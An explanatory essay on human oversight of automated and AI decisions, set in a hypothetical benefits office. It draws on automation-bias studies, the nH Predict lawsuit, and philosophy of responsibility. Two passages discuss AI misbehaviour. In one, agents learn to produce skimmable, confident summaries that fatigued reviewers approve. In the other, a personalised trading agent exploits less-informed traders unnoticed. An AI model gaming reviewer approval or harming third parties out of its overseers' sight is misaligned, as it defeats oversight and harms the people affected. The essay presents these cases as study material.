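One experiment suggests that expecting to justify their work can make people check an automated aid. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students perform a simulated flying task with an aid that sometimes failed to report a problem shown on the instruments and sometimes gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds than students who expected to justify something else or nothing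 at all.

The benefits office could apply this directly. Accountability might improve accuracy a lot if managers ask officers why they accepted a mark despite a contradictory letter, but it might not improve accuracy at all if managers ask only how many files officers finish. However, the students knew they would be questioned soon, whereas an appeal can take months to reach the officer.

In a less encouraging study by some of the same researchers, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that telling professional pilots they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This is some of the most direct evidence that something like felt responsibility helps catch errors. But it doesn't show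 that making pilots feel more responsible would improve their checking, because careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable.

### Signatures without a clear decision-maker

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the US government pays to cover mainly older people. Before a plan refuses care on medical grounds, federal rules require a physician or another suitable health professional to review the refusal. A dispute over UnitedHealth's plans illustrates that a professional's signature may be weak evidence of who made the decision.

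UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients' families alleged that the company used these estimates to end payments, overriding the patients' own doctors. Gene Lokken was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the company stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family then spent about $150,000 on his care. UnitedHealth says that its physicians, not nH Predict, make the coverage decisions, and that they use Medicare's criteria.

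In the same month, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth's internal target for 2023 was for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. For a 20-day stay, that is less than five hours. Former employees said they could lose their jobs if they missed the target.

UnitedHealth's statement and the STAT report could both be true. The program would then have supplied a number of days, managers would have pressured staff to keep to it, and a physician would have signed the refusal. The physician could say the file supported the refusal, the staff could say the physician decided, and the company could say the program was only a guide. A family asking why the payments stopped after 19 days might get a true answer from each of them without reaching anyone who had chosen that number.

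The complaint also alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If the figures are right, people who looked at a case again usually disagreed with the original refusal. But out of 100,000 refusals, only about 200 patients would have appealed and about 180 would have won, which is little evidence of how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong.

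A physician who disagrees with an AI tool may still hesitate to override it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary treatment. Overriding it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and if the tool is right, the patient comes to harm. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop rules shift responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. That would put doctors in a moral crumple zone if they had no realistic chance of catching the errors.

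### Supervising an AI agent

An AI agent carries out many steps, so there may be far more to approve. The officer's office might replace the classifier with an agent that requests bank records, compares them with the claim, drafts a letter and schedules the end of the payments. If the agent asks for approval 12 times per file and the officer handles 60 files in an eight-hour day, the officer has 720 requests to review and 40 seconds for each. An officer who used to have eight minutes per file would be in Sam's position at every step.

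Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents gradually weakens people's ability to oversee them. Users approve so many prompts that they stop paying attention. They also practise the task itself less, so they lose the expertise to notice when something is wrong. The argument extends psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that people become least prepared to intervene in the rare cases where it matters most.

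They also describe how careless approval could make the agents worse. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Tired officers approve these quickly, which reinforces the pattern. This could happen even if the agents had no intention of misleading anyone.

This position paper reports no new experiment. The feedback loop is plausible but hypothetical, and some of the evidence for declining skills comes from developers' own accounts of their work. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people read and evaluate search results, whereas agents take actions that somebody has to authorise while the work is under way. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show how quickly skills decline or whether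 the decline lasts.

Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and planted errors that test whether reviewers are still alert. They also recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The heart-sound experiment gives some reason to doubt that last remedy, at least when people have read that the system is highly accurate. Planted errors look more promising because an office can count how many its officers catch. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to monitor and discipline staff, and that people may learn to perform well on the measure instead of the job.

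An office could also reduce the number of approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three roles: people in the loop approve each decision, people on the loop monitor and step in when something unusual happens, and people over the loop set the objectives and review overall performance. The officer might approve only the step that stops a payment, while a supervisor reviews the agent's error rate every week. This would leave the officer more time for the decision that can harm a claimant, but mistakes in earlier steps could still distort the file the officer reads.

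### The case for keeping the rules

Reviewers can be worth having even if they miss many errors. Suppose 300 of 10,000 "overpaid" marks are wrong. If officers reject half of the wrong marks, 150 claimants keep money they would otherwise have lost. Officers will also reject some correct marks, and if they reject 2% of them, the office continues 194 payments it should have stopped. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to take money from someone who needs it than to overpay someone who doesn't qualify.

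Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. People with AI should do better than the AI alone, and they shouldn't do worse than people alone. In the first block of their study, people with AI were 81% accurate and the AI alone was 90% accurate, so removing the people would have improved accuracy. In the other three blocks, people with AI did better than the AI alone but worse than unassisted people, so keeping a human in the loop was worthwhile and using the AI was the mistake. Poor results from people working with a bad system can be a stronger argument against the system than against relying on people, though critics of oversight often use them to argue against relying on people. An office won't always know in advance which of these situations it is in, which is a reason to keep someone who can intervene.

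The other two purposes don't depend on catching many errors. A claimant whose payments stop needs someone who must explain why, whether the decision was right or wrong. Requiring human decisions can also give people a legal basis for complaint. In the nH Predict case, the plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he allowed a claim that the company had broken this promise, without ruling on whether it had.

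Many people also want a human to be involved. In the survey behind *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, respondents chose between hypothetical medical visits. Including a clinician made them about 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. An AI as accurate as a general practitioner added 19 points, and one that outperformed specialists added 33. Some respondents may have wanted a clinician because they expected one to catch the AI's mistakes, rather than as a matter of respect, and they might change their minds if they learned how often clinicians miss such mistakes.

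Green's objection about false security is the most serious reason to abandon these rules. An office that can point to a signature may feel less need to test its classifier or ask whether it should use one. But the objection is strongest against offices that overstate what a signature can do. The rules could keep the signature requirement so that claimants have a person to question, but bar an office from citing it as protection against errors until its officers have caught a reasonable proportion of deliberately planted errors.

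## Whether felt responsibility should match actual responsibility

An office that has its officers sign decisions, so that claimants have a person to question, may also want those officers to feel responsible for what they sign. Before encouraging this, it needs to know how responsible they ought to feel. After the appeal, Joel, who had signed without opening the file, rated his guilt at 0. Sam, who had 40 seconds and no letter to find, rated his at 95. Both ratings seem wrong, but we need a standard to say what they should have been.

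### Causal share, blame or duty

Suppose all three officers receive equal numbers of files marked "overpaid" and "correct". Over the past year, Maya went against both marks in 10% of files, Sam in 1% and Joel in none. Suppose also that the employer's letter was so badly worded that Maya's misreading of it was an honest mistake.

| | Maya | Sam | Joel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal share of the year's decisions | 47% | 8% | 0% |
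| Blame deserved for the stopped payment | None | None | A good deal |
| Duty to answer the claimant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If felt responsibility should match the causal share, Maya should feel the most responsible and Joel should feel no responsibility, although only he neglected his job. Under this standard, officers could also justify feeling less responsible by copying more marks. The causal share is a sensible standard only for an officer's belief about how much of the decision came from them.

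Matching felt responsibility to blameworthiness gives a better result for Joel. But if Maya and Sam felt nothing, they might see no reason to return the claimant's call, even though the claimant can rightly ask why they signed. Blameworthiness is the right standard for guilt, but felt responsibility concerns answering for the outcome, so it is best matched to the duty to answer, which all three officers have.

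Much of the disagreement about matching therefore comes from treating several feelings as one. An officer can judge their contribution accurately, blame themselves too harshly, and be unaware of the claimant's right to an explanation, all at the same time. The duty to answer can require more of one person than another, but it isn't divided into percentages. Sam may owe only an explanation, while Joel owes an explanation, an apology and a change in how he works.

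### Why accuracy matters

One reason for officers to want their feelings to be accurate is fairness to themselves. If Sam would tell a colleague in his position that she had done nothing wrong, he has no good reason to judge himself more harshly. Joel should be as strict with himself as he would be with a colleague who skipped files.

Accurate feelings of responsibility also help people learn from the right mistake. Joel feels nothing, so he has no motive to open the next file. Sam's guilt could be just as unhelpful. If he believes he overlooked something, he may resolve to read faster, and nobody will look into why the office never scanned the letter.

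Finally, feelings can affect the next decision. Feeling accountable may have helped the professional pilots to check the automation, but too much guilt could make decisions worse. Suppose an officer has Sam's 40 seconds and can reject any mark. Out of 1,000 "overpaid" marks, 30 are wrong, but the officer can't tell which. After a painful appeal, the officer starts rejecting one mark in ten to be safe. This may make the officer feel better, but the rejections are no more accurate than random ones. On average, they save 3 claimants and continue 97 payments that the office should have stopped.

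These are reasons for an officer's feelings of responsibility to roughly match the officer's fault. They don't show that the match should be exact, and there are several arguments that it shouldn't be.

### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees or hears about the accident, including a passenger in the cab, will be sorry that the child died. The driver will also feel what Williams called agent-regret, a painful wish that something he himself did had gone otherwise. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but Williams thought people would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily and soon felt no different from the passenger.

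The driver can feel agent-regret while knowing that he did nothing wrong, so it is not a mistaken kind of guilt. Williams suggested a test for it. Suppose the driver learns that an insurer has already compensated the family at no cost to him. Agent-regret would remain after the payment, so if the news settles his unease, he was only worried that the family would bear a cost that someone else could pay.

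The same test works for Sam. If the office repays the claimant with interest, Sam may still want to speak to them, because his signature stopped the money they needed for rent. On Williams's view, this wish is not irrational. It can be appropriate even if a low blame score is also correct.

A more practical explanation of people's doubts about the driver is that someone who excuses himself at once makes it harder to find out what happened. If Sam immediately says the letter was missing, he is right, but he may never ask how many other letters the office failed to scan. This probably explains part of the reaction but doesn't seem to explain all of it, because many people would still find it strange if an inquiry cleared the driver and he then thought of the child's death as something that had merely happened near him.

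### Equal fault and unequal harm

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, describes two drivers who are slightly at fault because they put off having their brakes checked, which makes an accident 10% more likely. A child runs in front of one of them and dies, while the other gets home safely. The first driver has nightmares, can't drive for weeks and wants to do something for the family. The second reads about the accident the next morning, has his own brakes fixed and never neglects them again, but loses no sleep over it.

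Wolf accepts that the two drivers deserve equal blame, but it is harder to say how much they should blame themselves. If both should feel as the lucky driver does, someone who has just killed a child should be able to drive the next day without difficulty. If both should feel as the unlucky driver does, someone who hurt nobody should have nightmares. A level in between seems wrong for both. There is no rule for converting a degree of blameworthiness into the proper amount of guilt, so even when everyone agrees about the fault, we can't say exactly how much guilt would match it.

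Her solution is a virtue that she can find no name for. People who have it take responsibility for what they do and its consequences, and they interpret "what they do" broadly when there is a loss to bear. They offer to pay for a vase they broke even if it is unclear whether they were at fault. Both drivers deserve the same blame, but only the driver who hit the child has an occasion to show this virtue.

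Wolf gives two reasons for thinking that a willingness to take responsibility for accidental harm is a virtue. It resembles generosity, because the person gives more than justice requires. It is also part of what she calls psychic health, since people who have it accept that they affect others in ways they can't control. Generosity alone wouldn't explain why people expect someone who broke a vase to offer to make up for the loss, but are slightly puzzled when a bystander makes the same offer.

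Wolf's examples include people in government offices who sign things they ought to stop, which describes Joel well. Suppose his colleague Nina also signs without opening files, but by luck every mark she signed this week was correct. Nina and Joel deserve the same blame for skipping files, and she should change her habits as much as he should. Joel also needs to phone the claimant affected by his error. An office that disciplined Joel and ignored Nina would be punishing bad luck. It could easily do this unintentionally because, as Wolf points out, people mostly hear about negligence after it has caused harm.

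She also considers whether the extra feeling can be separated from guilt, so that Joel would feel as much guilt as Nina, plus some agent-regret. She finds this too neat, because she thinks the two feelings merge when a fault causes harm, and that it is reasonable for people's self-blame to depend on both the fault and the harm. So if Joel's guilt rating on a questionnaire rises to 60 after he meets the claimant, while Nina's is 30, that doesn't show that either of them has misjudged how much blame they deserve.

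Wolf recognises that taking more responsibility is not always better, but she leaves open how much is right. The question is serious for the officer because mistakes recur in the job, whereas a lorry driver might have one such accident in a lifetime. An officer who handles 30 "overpaid" marks a day for 200 days a year handles 6,000. If 3% are wrong and the officer catches half of those, 90 claimants a year wrongly lose their payments. An officer who felt about each of them as the driver feels about the child would soon be unable to work, so psychic health would be a reason against the feeling. For people who make decisions in bulk, the virtue is probably better understood as a readiness to answer for their decisions and to correct mistakes that come to light.

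### Becoming responsible by choice

David Enoch, in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), agrees with Williams that agent-regret is often appropriate. But he thinks this shows what people have a duty to do next, not that they were already responsible for what happened. He argues that people can sometimes make themselves responsible for something by an act of will, much as they can take on an obligation by making a promise.

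This power has limits. People are responsible for their own actions whether or not they accept it, and nobody today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, however sincerely they claim responsibility. Enoch uses the term penumbral agency for the cases in between, which include the uncontrolled consequences of one's actions, the behaviour of one's young children and the actions of one's country. People aren't initially responsible for these things, but they can become responsible by taking responsibility, and sometimes they have a duty to do so.

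Under Enoch's distinction, luck can affect what people must do without affecting how much blame they deserve. The unlucky driver has a duty that the lucky one lacks, but other duties depend on circumstances too.

At the benefits office, Sam's signature is his own action, so he has to explain it whatever he feels. The unpaid rent resulted from a letter he never saw, so it is in the penumbra. He could take on the job of finding out what happened to the letter and making sure the claimant gets the money back. A mistake in another country's benefits system is beyond his reach.

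One argument against requiring an exact match is that people can take on responsibilities they didn't have before. If Sam feels that the claimant's problem is his to sort out, and acts on that feeling, it becomes his responsibility. Until then, he felt more responsible than he was, but this wasn't an error that somebody should have corrected. The argument covers only duties that he can take on. Believing that the loss was his fault would still be a mistake, because accepting blame can't make him at fault.

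### Taking responsibility for an AI system

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) uses similar ideas to explain what the makers of AI systems owe the people their systems harm. Goetze gives the example of a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents didn't do it and may not deserve blame, but they should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger might, would fail to understand something about being parents.

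Goetze calls the parents' position moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. Software developers are in this position because they choose a system's training data and goals and decide when training is finished, even if they can't predict what the system will do. When the system causes harm, they should apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where possible and change it.

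For the benefits office, this account is useful mainly because it covers the supplier's engineers as well as the officer. The engineers know that the classifier mistakes refunds for wages, and they can retrain it. Sam is also entangled with the classifier because he helps put its marks into effect, but he can do little beyond explaining his part.

The account is less convincing about how much each person owes. Goetze thinks that entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to someone's identity. A devoted officer would then owe the claimant more than one who took the job for the pay, even though both signed the same decision, and Joel could reduce his obligations by caring less about his work. Goetze could answer that the obligation depends on the officer's role rather than their attachment to it, but then identity would explain little of the obligation. Treating uncertainty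 as the source of the obligation raises a similar problem. A detailed record of what the officer and the software each did would make the boundary between them clearer, but the claimant would need an apology and an explanation just as much.

Goetze's developers take responsibility after something has gone wrong, whereas Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that military commanders should accept it in advance for autonomous weapons. To hold the post, a commander would have to accept blame and punishment for anything the weapons do. They compare this to a patient accepting the risks of an operation by consenting to it, and to people taking on duties with a new job.

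Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, replies that blame requires fault. Suppose Sam's contract commits him to accepting blame for every wrong decision he signs. If he was careless, he deserves blame regardless of the contract. If he wasn't, accepting blame can't make him blameworthy, just as declaring themselves hateful doesn't make people hateful.

Criminal law allows strict liability, which means conviction without proof of fault, so perhaps Sam could accept something similar. Kiener argues that strict liability suits minor offences with little stigma, and that its burdens normally fall on those who benefit most from the risky activity. But Sam isn't the main beneficiary of quick reviews, just as a commander isn't the main beneficiary of a war. Accepting the risk when he took the job also gave Sam very little control, because he couldn't foresee which errors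 he would be held responsible for. The office could make the arrangement fairer by letting officers decline responsibility case by case, but then perhaps nobody would accept it when it was needed.

Kiener thinks, however, that people can take on answerability, either in advance or after the harm. His argument starts from promises. Someone who makes a promise owes it to the recipient to keep it, and only the recipient can release them, so the recipient gains more than a prediction of what the other person will do. People harmed by an AI system have a similar interest in being owed an explanation. An official who explains only because they feel like it does not satisfy that interest, because they could stop at any moment.

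Only people involved in developing or using the system can meaningfully take on this duty. Kiener suggests considering how close each person was to the outcome and how important their contribution was. Sam was closest to the stopped payment, but the manager's time limit contributed more, and only the manager can explain why it was 40 seconds. The office could therefore decide in advance that the manager will answer for errors that officers had no chance to catch, leaving Sam to explain what he did with his 40 seconds.

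Kiener admits that a voluntary power doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer, since everyone may decline to use it. He would allow employers to make answerability a condition of certain jobs, which he thinks is fair because having to explain oneself is a much lighter burden than blame. In a later book, Kiener (2025) makes strict moral answerability his main solution to what he calls the Lorry Driver Paradox, three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true. In his 2022 paper, strict answerability means that someone has to answer for their conduct whether or not they acted intentionally or carelessly. Public officials already have a similar duty of public accountability, so naming one mainly lets the claimant know whom to ask. That still helps a good deal when the claimant has been repeatedly transferred between departments.

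Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, in *Find the Gap* (2024), doubt that a lack of control and knowledge is unique to AI, because people often lack both when no machine is involved. They favour forward-looking theories, on which holding people responsible helps them become better agents. They think the important gap lies in vulnerability, which people and AI systems don't share. On a forward-looking theory, Joel's lack of guilt matters because guilt might get him to open files. Sam's guilt is much harder to justify, because the letter was missing and guilt can't help him read it better.

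### Guilt as a substitute for control

Suppose a manager tries to make officers feel more responsible by sending them photographs of claimants whose payments they wrongly stopped. Joel may start opening his files. Sam will sleep badly but keep signing, because he still has only 40 seconds and half of the letters are still missing. The office will receive fewer complaints about indifferent staff without spending anything on scanning or hiring.

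This looks like exploitation. The office benefits from fast reviews and passes the moral discomfort to the officers, who have the least power to prevent the errors. The arrangement is a moral crumple zone in which the officers also blame themselves.

Wolf's argument does not support the manager. She thinks the unlucky driver should feel terrible at first, but that other people should try to console him by pointing out how small his fault was. A manager who tries to make Sam feel worse is doing the opposite, and is hardly a neutral observer after setting the time limit. Generosity also has to be voluntary. If Sam phones the claimant because he wants to, that is admirable, but a compulsory display of remorse is just another task. If the office praises officers who take responsibility for everything, those who judge themselves accurately will start to look callous.

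Discomfort may push powerless people to demand power, and Sam might never report the time limit if he felt fine about it. But his discomfort helps only if he has a safe way to report the limit and someone who will act on the report. An office that has both could ask him what is going wrong without making him feel guilty first.

Despite this objection, Sam still owes the claimant an explanation of what he did, and giving one may be a relief. Showing Joel the letter and telling him what happened to the claimant isn't exploitation either, since he has the time and authority to act differently tomorrow. Before trying to make anyone feel more responsible, a manager should be able to say what that person would do differently with the next file. For Joel the answer is obvious. If there is no answer, as with Sam, the manager should change something else.

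### Correcting a mismatch

An office that finds a mismatch can deal with it in three steps.

1. **Establish the officer's actual control and duty.** The relevant facts are how much time the officer had, what was in the file, whether they could reject the mark, and what their job required. These facts should come from records and mock files, not from control ratings.
2. **Find out what is out of line.** The officer's sense of agency may not fit their real influence, or their felt responsibility may not fit their duty to answer. Moral accountability can't be mistaken, but the office can hold the wrong person to account.
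3. **Change the power first, then the assignment of accountability, then the feeling,** unless there is a reason to use a different order.

Changing the officer's power comes first because it can prevent the next error and changes what the officer should be accountable for and feel. If the office reassures Sam that he isn't to blame and then gives him 30 minutes per file, he will need to take his next mistake more seriously than the last one. Assigning responsibility comes next because how responsible people feel depends partly on what others hold them responsible for. Feelings come last because they may correct themselves once the first two are fixed.

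| Case | What is out of line | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Sam feels very guilty, and the office plans to discipline him | His guilt and the assignment of blame, both because he lacked power | Give him time and complete files, make the manager answer for the time limit, then show him what the inquiry found |
| Joel feels nothing, although he had 30 minutes and the letter | His felt responsibility and his guilt | Show him the letter and have him explain himself to the claimant |
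| The screen shows "payment stopped" before an officer signs | The officer's sense of agency, which is too low | Correct the display |
| The "sign" button does nothing, but an officer believes that it stops payments | The officer's sense of agency, which is too high | Repair the button, or tell the officer and move the duty to someone who can intervene |
| An officer feels guilty about a decision that a colleague signed | The officer's guilt | Reassure the officer, but don't forbid a kind letter |

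Distress is one of two common reasons to depart from the usual order. If Sam can't sleep, somebody should tell him today that he couldn't have known about the letter, even if new time limits will take months. But the office shouldn't substitute that conversation for the time limits.

Giving people more power over a decision can also make it worse. In the rectangle experiment, the weaker students did this when they overruled the accurate system. If officers can't recognise a wrong mark even with plenty of time, the office should give both the checking and accountability for it to people who can.

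The procedure should also stop short of making every feeling match actual responsibility. If Sam accepts that he did nothing wrong but still thinks about the claimant when the rent is due, he feels some agent-regret, which does not need to be corrected.

### What the remedies are known to change

Of the remedies, explanations have the most direct evidence about the sense of agency, but it is mixed. Explanations partly restored felt control in the driving preprint but slightly reduced the business students' sense of autonomy. Neither result shows that people felt more obliged to answer for the outcome. Explanations can affect accountability by giving people knowledge. If the software shows Maya that the mark is based on a deposit that looks like wages, she has more reason to check whether it was a refund, and less of an excuse if she doesn't.

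Named ownership, in which a particular person must answer for an outcome, changes accountability immediately, provided they have the power and information to do the job. Its effect on felt responsibility is unclear, because the experiments that made students and pilots accountable measured their performance, not how responsible they felt. People could perform better because they felt responsible or because they feared having to explain themselves.

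Decision logs mainly help an inquiry establish what happened. A log that records the time spent on each file would protect Sam and expose Joel. It might also make officers expect more blame without making them feel they owe claimants anything, as happened with Tom after his manager announced an audit.

There is some direct evidence that extra time increases felt responsibility. Cadets rated their responsibility slightly higher when they had 11 more seconds to decide. This does not show that going from 40 seconds to 30 minutes would have the same effect, or that the cadets felt more obliged to answer for the outcome. The effect on accountability is more straightforward, because an officer who has enough time can no longer claim there was no time.

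Authority to refuse is essential to control, but the evidence that it affects felt responsibility is indirect. People in the gambling experiment felt much less responsible when someone else chose for them. This suggests having a say matters, although being able to veto a choice is different from making it. The power to refuse is clearly not enough by itself, because responsibility ratings fell in the 2023 drone experiment even though the cadets could always refuse.

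| Remedy | Sense of agency | Felt responsibility | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Raised felt control in a driving task; slightly lowered autonomy in an office task | No direct evidence | Adds knowledge, so removes some excuses |
| Named ownership | No direct evidence | Tests of performance only | Settles who must answer, if the person has power and information |
| Decision logs | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Show what each person could have done |
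| Extra time | No direct evidence | Slightly higher ratings, with seconds instead of minutes | Removes an excuse |
| Authority to refuse | Indirect evidence from tasks that varied choice | Indirect evidence; not enough to keep ratings up | Supplies part of the control condition |

The gaps in the first two columns matter less than they seem to, because an office that wants fewer errors and a proper answer for claimants has good reasons to provide time, authority and a named person even if this doesn't change how anyone feels. The evidence is more of a problem for software marketed as making reviewers "feel in control", because raising the sense of agency could be useless or even harmful.

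*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical paper, describes how a well-personalised AI agent might do harm. In its example, an investor uses a trading agent trained on three years of her own transactions. Its trades feel like hers, so she approves them all. Under competitive pressure, the agent starts to exploit less-informed traders. Even if she sees these trades, she takes them for her own skilful strategy and doesn't think of stopping them. The paper argues that people scrutinise an action morally when they notice a mismatch between what they want and what is happening, and that a well-personalised agent makes the mismatch harder to notice.

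The paper predicts that users of personalised agents will keep a strong sense of agency while harmful behaviour develops, and will begin to override the agent only after a delay. This differs from the usual worry that people feel too distant from what a machine does. Warnings and override buttons would still be necessary but might not be enough, so developers would also have to correct the agent's learned tendencies. The paper has no experiment to support these predictions. At the benefits office, for example, an assistant trained on an officer's past decisions might learn the officer's own habit of mistaking refunds for wages, and its drafts would then look right to the only person checking them. Asking officers to decide before they see the draft wouldn't expose a shared mistake, and deciding first didn't help in the heart-sound experiment either.

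An office could fill some of the gaps in the table by introducing one remedy at a time for randomly chosen teams. It could ask officers to rate separately how much control they had, how guilty they felt and how much they owed the claimant, and count how many planted errors they caught. The results could show, for example, that extra time makes officers feel more responsible but doesn't help them catch more errors.
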